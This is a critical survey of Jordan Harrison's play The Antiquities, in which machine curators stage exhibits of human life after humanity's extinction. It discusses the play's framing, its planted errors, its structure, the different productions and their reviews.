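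Harrison sounds fairly calm about human extinction. He told Soloski that he tries not to write dystopias, because they bore him, and that he now expects humans to be gone somewhat sooner than he thought as a child. In the Goodman's programme he won't quite call himself resigned, but says that accepting the possibility makes it easier to think about the beautiful things people have done. He also reminded Sinha that people expected the telephone to ruin human life, "and yet we're still here." The telephone is weak evidence about AI, because it couldn't do its owner's job. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with his belief that something will replace humans before long.

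When Weinert-Kendt asked whether his work was cautionary, Harrison said he hoped it was "not merely cautionary". Sanford goes further and argues that a cautionary tale about AI would be too obvious for Harrison. In an excerpt on BroadwayWorld, Brian Scott Lipton of Cititour says the play is not a cautionary tale, since AI is here to stay. Harry sees no hope in the play.

Many critics still took the play as a warning. Torre called it "hauntingly cautionary" and thought its point was that humans, unlike the dinosaurs, will have caused their own extinction. Scheck called it a provocative cautionary tale, "not that one was needed". In *An Alarming Futuristic Time Capsule Undone by Lifeless Design*, David Greenham (2026) thought its message was that people's choices matter, and urged readers to disrupt the plans of technology billionaires. Neena Arndt, the Goodman's dramaturg, comes closest to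 Harrison's own position, writing in the theatre's programme that the play is as much a love letter to humanity as a cautionary tale.

The curators announce the extinction in the first few minutes, so only the audience can still act on the play's warning and prevent it. Noveck shuddered at the missed chances to choose differently, but the exhibits offer few good choices. If the writer refused her node, she would lose her career while the other writers kept theirs. Only an agreement among the writers, similar to the strike Harrison joined in 2023, would help her. In these future exhibits, people first act together in 2076, when they are already losing the war.

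## The machine curators, the mirrored structure and the critics' verdicts

The New York production began in darkness that lasted long enough, according to New York Theatre Guide, for people to suspect a technical fault. Then the lights came up on the two curators, who stared at the audience as if it were the display. Here the curators establish who is supposed to have made the exhibits, and most of the arguments about the play come back to this framing.

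### The prologue and the reliquary

The curators begin by practising phrases humans used to say, such as "Thank you for coming." In dialogue printed by twi-ny, Woman 1 is fond of "Look alive" because it amuses her that living people might have needed to pretend. The visitors, who normally exist everywhere at once, are then told to imagine being in a single room, in a body that can die and is heavy enough to "smoosh" the seat, as Schneider reports. Woman 1 also describes food moving through that body. TheaterMania's critic, Zachary Stewart, compares her tone to that of an adult patiently telling a five-year-old how people went to the bathroom before plumbing.

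The curators hope that studying humans will help the machines understand themselves. Baldwin thought this a poor reason for such advanced beings to care what people ate or wore, but it seems a good one. People fill museums with dinosaurs even though they aren't descended from them, and these machines have a closer connection to humans, who built them.

Harrison told Weinert-Kendt that the play uses the theatre building as a special effect, since the seats and the room are supposed not to exist. He suspects a film would have put a glowing blue outline around the two women. On stage they look like two ordinary actresses, and only their words reveal that they are machines, as with the Prime in *Marjorie Prime*. Noveck enjoyed the resulting regress, in which real people imagine being machines that imagine being people at a play. She also considered it a tribute to theatre, because the spectators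 really do have bodies and are in the room.

After the first visit to 2240, the scenes stop and the audience sees the reliquary. Polinsky lists eleven objects in order: fire, a light bulb, a dial telephone, a Betamax tape (which got a laugh), a computer, a flip phone, a smartphone, a teddy bear, an arm cast, a clarinet and a crop top. Third Coast Review also counted eleven in Chicago, though other critics remember a butter churn, and Harrison mentions a battered bottle of Soylent, a meal-replacement drink. The arm cast is signed, and the museum has pieced it together much as the Metropolitan Museum would restore a Greek vase.

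An offstage voice worries that displaying the objects as curiosities may trivialise the suffering of the people who owned them. It says destroying them might be more responsible, but the machines could still learn about their own origins from them. The voice admits that machines had a role in the extinction and doubts that they can see past that role. It asks of their attempt to portray humans, "are we merely making a portrait of ourselves?"

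The curators have good reason to ask, because nearly every scene they chose includes one of their technological ancestors. Farming appears only after machines have driven people back to it, and the clarinet appears as medical equipment.

The voice can't tell whether the objects are tools or had some religious use. It says that written accounts suggest human life was messy, and that much of it took place "in the chasm of accident between a Zero and a One". It then lists things that might have happened there, including hurt feelings, awkward pauses and a good cry. Schneider called the reliquary Harrison's most sublime moment but objected that quantum processors are no longer limited to zero and one. The line is a good metaphor, but an odd one for a computer to use, because even ordinary computers store every shade of grey in a photograph as a string of zeros and ones.

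In his museum essay, Harrison also describes a pitcher of water that stands in front of the whistleblower in 2023 while she warns the lawyers about AI. The audience later sees the same pitcher behind glass, several thousand years old. By then, he writes, everyone except the audience has forgotten the woman and her prophecy.

This illustrates what tends to survive, but it conflicts with the premise that the machines are telling the story. If they have forgotten the whistleblower, they can't know about the meeting they just re-enacted. Either they invented her and her warning to go with an old pitcher, or Harrison was treating the meeting as a real event and forgot for a moment who was telling the story. The first possibility is more fun, because it would mean the machines came up with the person who sees the danger while there is still time to act.

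### The planted errors

Harrison put small mistakes into the exhibits to remind the audience that machines made the exhibits. He described the mistakes to Weinert-Kendt as "a little bit of sand in the ointment", and the company was still adjusting them in its last two rehearsals. The regular in the 1978 bar dials the telephone before he lifts the receiver. A doctor tests a patient's reflexes with a clarinet. The Tech reports from Boston that somebody takes a bottle of shampoo out of a refrigerator and drinks it. Noveck saw a character put a videocassette in the refrigerator. Schneider writes that the curators have only a rough idea of how to use a butter churn.

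The telephone is the cleverest of these. Harrison imagines that the machines have seen photographs of people using phones. A photograph shows a hand on the dial and a receiver at an ear but not which came first, so a machine that had learned from pictures might well reproduce the right actions in the wrong order.

It is also the one that misfired. Thom Geier, the critic for Culture Sauce, took the mistake as a sign of "the youth of the creative team", saying old-timers would know that the man had to pick up the handset and wait for a dial tone. Geier was right about the telephone but wrong to blame the creative team. Harrison was 47 when the play reached Chicago, and he had told the Goodman's programme that he got through college without ever Googling anything or looking at a cell phone in a queue.

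He can hardly be blamed for this, since a young props department could easily have made the same mistake, and the gesture itself doesn't show whether the error is the curators' or the theatre's. The clarinet is a better clue because no theatre company would use one on a patient's knee by accident. But a play full of such obvious errors would become the comedy of misunderstandings that Harrison had already abandoned. Noveck noticed some of the errors but did not always realise that they were clues. Scheck found them consistently clever, and Baldwin enjoyed them more than almost anything else in the Boston production and wanted more.

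In *The Motel of THE ANTIQUITIES*, an essay for Playwrights Horizons, Nasser (2025) says the play reminded him of David Macaulay's picture book *Motel of the Mysteries*, which is built entirely on such errors. Nasser is a science journalist who once catalogued old scientific instruments for a university museum. In Macaulay's book, an archaeologist of the year 4022 digs up a motel, takes it for a burial ground, and decides that a toilet seat cover is a sacred headdress and the television an altar. Macaulay's readers get every joke because they always know what the object really is, whereas Harrison's audience has to notice the mistake first.

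Awkwardly, the errors also provide an excuse for every other weakness in the play. Off Off Online's reviewer couldn't tell whether the clichés in the realistic scenes belonged to the AI or to Harrison. Nobody could, since a clumsy line looks the same on the page whether a machine or a playwright wrote it. It seems fairest to blame the curators only for mistakes that show the audience something about machines, as the telephone does, and to blame Harrison for the rest.

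### What the curators ought to know

Harry thought the frame didn't make sense on inspection, because the scenes are too detailed and too human to be guesses based on a few old objects. He also asked why AI would have to guess what the objects were for if it has accumulated everything people knew and could google them.

The first half of this objection is weaker than it looks. The curators say they have recovered scraps of language as well as devices, and the voice in the reliquary mentions written accounts. Detail also isn't evidence of knowledge. A historical novelist can describe a conversation that nobody recorded, and present-day chatbots readily invent background details. The curators could have a lot of material about people in general and still know nothing about this particular barman.

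Harry's other question is harder to answer. Schneider could forgive machines for not understanding a musical instrument, but he expected them to be more careful about the history of technology because it is their own history. Woman 2 says that much has been lost. This is possible over two thousand years, and plenty of people already own tapes they can't play. But the curators also tell the visitors in the epilogue that they have forever. If these minds don't die, some of those that fought the guerrillas in 2076 should still be around, and Harrison doesn't explain why the curators can't ask them how a telephone worked.

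Schneider also complains that the voice in the reliquary sounds "so spot-on human". He thinks a real AI would want to improve on human life and present it according to its own taste, and that much of a play it wrote to please itself would be gibberish to people. He would have liked to hear some of that gibberish, "as insistent as the howl of a dial-up modem". The curators are deliberately imitating a human evening at the theatre, which answers his objection except in the reliquary, where the machines are talking among themselves about their own museum and still sound like a thoughtful person at a conference on museum ethics.

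BroadwayWorld's Boston critic had the reverse complaint. The critic was puzzled that the curators walked and talked like stock robots when they appeared as themselves, since they imitate people so well inside the exhibits. In New York, Kristen Sieh and Amelia Workman played the curators with more restraint. They stood stiffly and looked faintly disdainful, and microphones gave their voices a slightly mechanical edge.

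Noveck was bothered that the later exhibits are so American, but she offered a defence. Americans had designed most of the AI systems then in use, so machines descended from them might well give American life too much weight. She added that this was already less true than it had been two weeks earlier, presumably because the Chinese company DeepSeek had just become famous. Harrison's actual reason was that he used his own memories, but Noveck's defence suits the fiction because a museum with an unexamined bias is more believable than one without.

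### Going forward and coming back

The play moves forward through twelve exhibits before returning to them. Third Coast Review counts fifteen time periods, probably because some of the return visits are set a little later than the first. The writer's consultation may be one of these. A photo caption in Baldwin's review dates a scene with a father and son to 2015, which would put Kyle's talk with Robyn a year after the engineers chose her voice. David Spencer's review for Aisle Say describes the play as a dozen or so miniature two-act plays, with all the first acts going forward and the second acts coming back. Some second acts continue the same evening, as at Mary Shelley's campfire, and others are sequels.

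The play reminded both Noveck and Weinert-Kendt of David Mitchell's novel *Cloud Atlas*, which interrupts a series of stories set in different centuries and then finishes them in reverse order. Harrison's dramaturg, Sarah Lunnie, preferred to talk about rhyme, meaning that one scene need not cause the next, but something in it should echo the neighbouring scene and its own second half.

Harrison admits in the Goodman Theatre's programme that the forward half is "relentless, and unsparing", because the audience has to leave each group of characters as soon as it gets to know them. A New York spectator told him that this was why going back to them was so satisfying. Harrison thinks the time away makes people feel differently about the characters, who have become part of the audience's shared memory. He told Weinert-Kendt that the first half is a sort of march towards extinction, and that he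 sees the return, once the plot is over, as "almost a kind of elegy".

He has a point about the plot. As the play moves forward to 2240, a spectator watches each invention partly to see what harm it will do. On the way back, the spectator already knows and can pay more attention to the people. Ross found the play cold and distancing until it turned back. But an elegy also needs somebody to mourn, and Harrison divides a little over an hour and a half among 47 characters.

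The nine actors play about five parts each, and the programme lists them only as Man 1 to 4, Woman 1 to 4 and Boy. The doubling fits the frame, in which the museum's performers have to play all the humans themselves. It also links the couples of 1816 and 2240. In the New York production, Marchánt Davis and Amelia Workman played both Byron and Claire, who are expecting a child in 1816, and the last couple in 2240, who doubt there is any point in having one. The audience heard Workman announce that humanity is finished before she returned as Claire in the final exhibit and praised being alive.

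The curators come forward again after the campfire. Woman 1 says humans considered themselves the final step of evolution, but "they were a transitional species. A blip on the timeline." Nasser heard gratitude in the machines' closing speech and found it surprisingly convincing. The curators then let the visitors go, telling them they can thank their heavy bodies and leave them behind, along with hunger, age, distance and the worry about having enough time left. The speech is kind but slightly smug, and neither curator seems to consider that machines might be a transitional species too.

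### The case against the design

Several critics thought the structure weakened the characters. Culture Sauce's Geier called it tidy and schematic. He thought its strict, machine-like pattern undercut the play's sympathy for messy human experience. There were also so many characters that he never came to care much about any of them. Scheck found some choppiness and thought the changes of direction could be confusing. Noveck and Ross both admired the play but said it was more intellectual than emotional.

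Critics disagreed most about the second half, when the play returns to its earlier stories. New York Theatre Guide's Joe Dziemianowicz thought it deepened every story. Jonathan Mandell, in an excerpt in BroadwayWorld's *Review Roundup* (2025), was glad that some of the stories ended satisfyingly but felt there were too many of them. The Tech's critic found the second visits sometimes repetitive. They are probably all right about different scenes. Seeing Stuart alive again after his funeral changes the meaning of his first scene. Other second visits mainly tell the audience what happened next, and spectators who have understood the pattern know exactly how many are left.

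David Cote of the *Observer*, also in BroadwayWorld's roundup, liked the idea but felt the execution "lacks a certain audacity". He wondered what Caryl Churchill would have done with it. Noveck thought Harrison's play had more narrative drive than Churchill's *Love and Information*, which is made up of dozens of very short scenes. Cote had seen the material before on screen. So had Spencer, who listed the Cybermen and the Borg among the predecessors, but he credited Harrison with knowing the genre and not pretending to have invented it.

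Cote's criticism is the hardest to answer. The premise allows for almost anything, including the machine-made nonsense that Schneider wanted, but Harrison uses it mostly for well-made realistic scenes with a twist. He wanted warm scenes inside a cold frame, and a stranger play would probably have lost the mother and son with their Betamax tapes. Still, his choice leaves the frame much bolder than most of the scenes in it.

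### New York's walls and Boston's robots

The same script looked very different in New York and Boston. Paul Steinberg's movable walls of brushed metal reminded TheaterMania's critic of a holodeck, the room in *Star Trek* that can simulate any place. They reminded Dziemianowicz of an elevator, which he thought suitable because humanity was going down. Tyler Micoleau's lighting gave each period its own look, from a dim bulb in 1910 to flat, baking sun in 2240. A digital clock above the stage showed the year, according to Chicago Theatre Review. Noveck found that the blackouts often lasted just long enough to be uncomfortable.

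In Alex Lonati's Boston production, the scene changes took place in view of the audience. At the end of each exhibit, the actors dropped their human manner and moved the chairs and tables like robots. Greenham thought this ruined a strong script, because each short scene had to rebuild its energy from nothing and the whole thing felt like a 1950s science fiction film. BroadwayWorld's critic also blamed the robotic changes for the slow pace. Drexel (2026), in *Can't Sleep, The A.I. Will Eat Me*, disagreed and found the cast's fixed smiles and geometric movements suitably creepy.

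One advantage of Lonati's approach is that a spectator who has just watched a robot put down a chair is less likely to think the production made a mistake when a character drinks shampoo. New York's smooth scene changes let people forget the machines, which made the scenes warmer but such errors easier to misread. On the whole, the warmth seems to matter more to Harrison's scenes, since most of the praise for the play is for its human characters.

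### Reviews, ratings and awards

New York's critics were mostly favourable, with reservations. BroadwayWorld gave ten reviews an average score of 7.1 out of 10, classing four as positive and six as mixed. Scheck and Torre each gave the play four stars out of five, although Torre found it preachy at times. Geier gave it three. TheaterMania called it a must-see. The *Wall Street Journal* was the most enthusiastic, and SpeakEasy's publicity quotes it calling the play a "meticulously structured and brilliantly imagined drama".

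Jesse Green of the *New York Times* thought some scenes beautifully drawn and others, such as the one set in 2076, little more than place fillers. The Goodman Theatre's page for the play quotes him selectively, attributing the word "compelling" to the *Times*. The word probably comes from his description of the timeline as a "compelling if somewhat overbearing structural device", which appears in a longer excerpt on Show-Score, a site that collects theatre reviews.

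BroadwayWorld counted no negative reviews, but that also depends on which reviews it included. Komisar (2025), in *"The Antiquities" is a pretentious and boring science fiction play about AI*, said she hadn't seen a show so pretentious or so boring in years. She disliked the undeveloped scenes and the simulated oral sex, and suggested that Harrison had fed some dates and events to an AI writing app and staged what came out. Harrison did want people to believe that a machine had written these scenes, but Komisar meant it as a criticism. Nasser, who was writing for the theatre that produced the play, was sure that ChatGPT could never have written it, and cited the nose job, the structure and the jokes about modems.

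Audiences liked the play about as much as the critics did. Show-Score members' 80 ratings averaged 74 per cent, with 73 per cent positive and 15 per cent negative. BroadwayWorld's readers gave it only 4.4 out of 10, though a few low votes can pull down such a score. The production also earned New York theatre award nominations from the Lucille Lortel Awards, the Drama League and the Outer Critics Circle.

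Chicago's reviews were more favorable, at least by their ratings. Theatre In Chicago, which collects local reviews, lists thirteen, with six marked "highly recommended" and seven "recommended". The *Tribune*, the *Reader* and the *Daily Herald* are in the higher group. The "recommended" group covers a wide range of opinion. It includes Chicago Theatre Review, whose critic found much of the play hard to watch and expected audiences to love it or hate it. *NewCity* contradicted Geier directly: "You care about these people, however briefly you know them."

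Boston's critics gave the play the coolest reviews of the three cities and disagreed about what had gone wrong. Greenham defended the script and blamed the production, while Baldwin praised the cast but found the script tedious after the first fifteen minutes. BroadwayWorld's critic found the direction sluggish but thought the poignant writing made up for it. Drexel was lukewarm because she doesn't much care for evenings of short scenes, but the friend she brought enjoyed the play very much.
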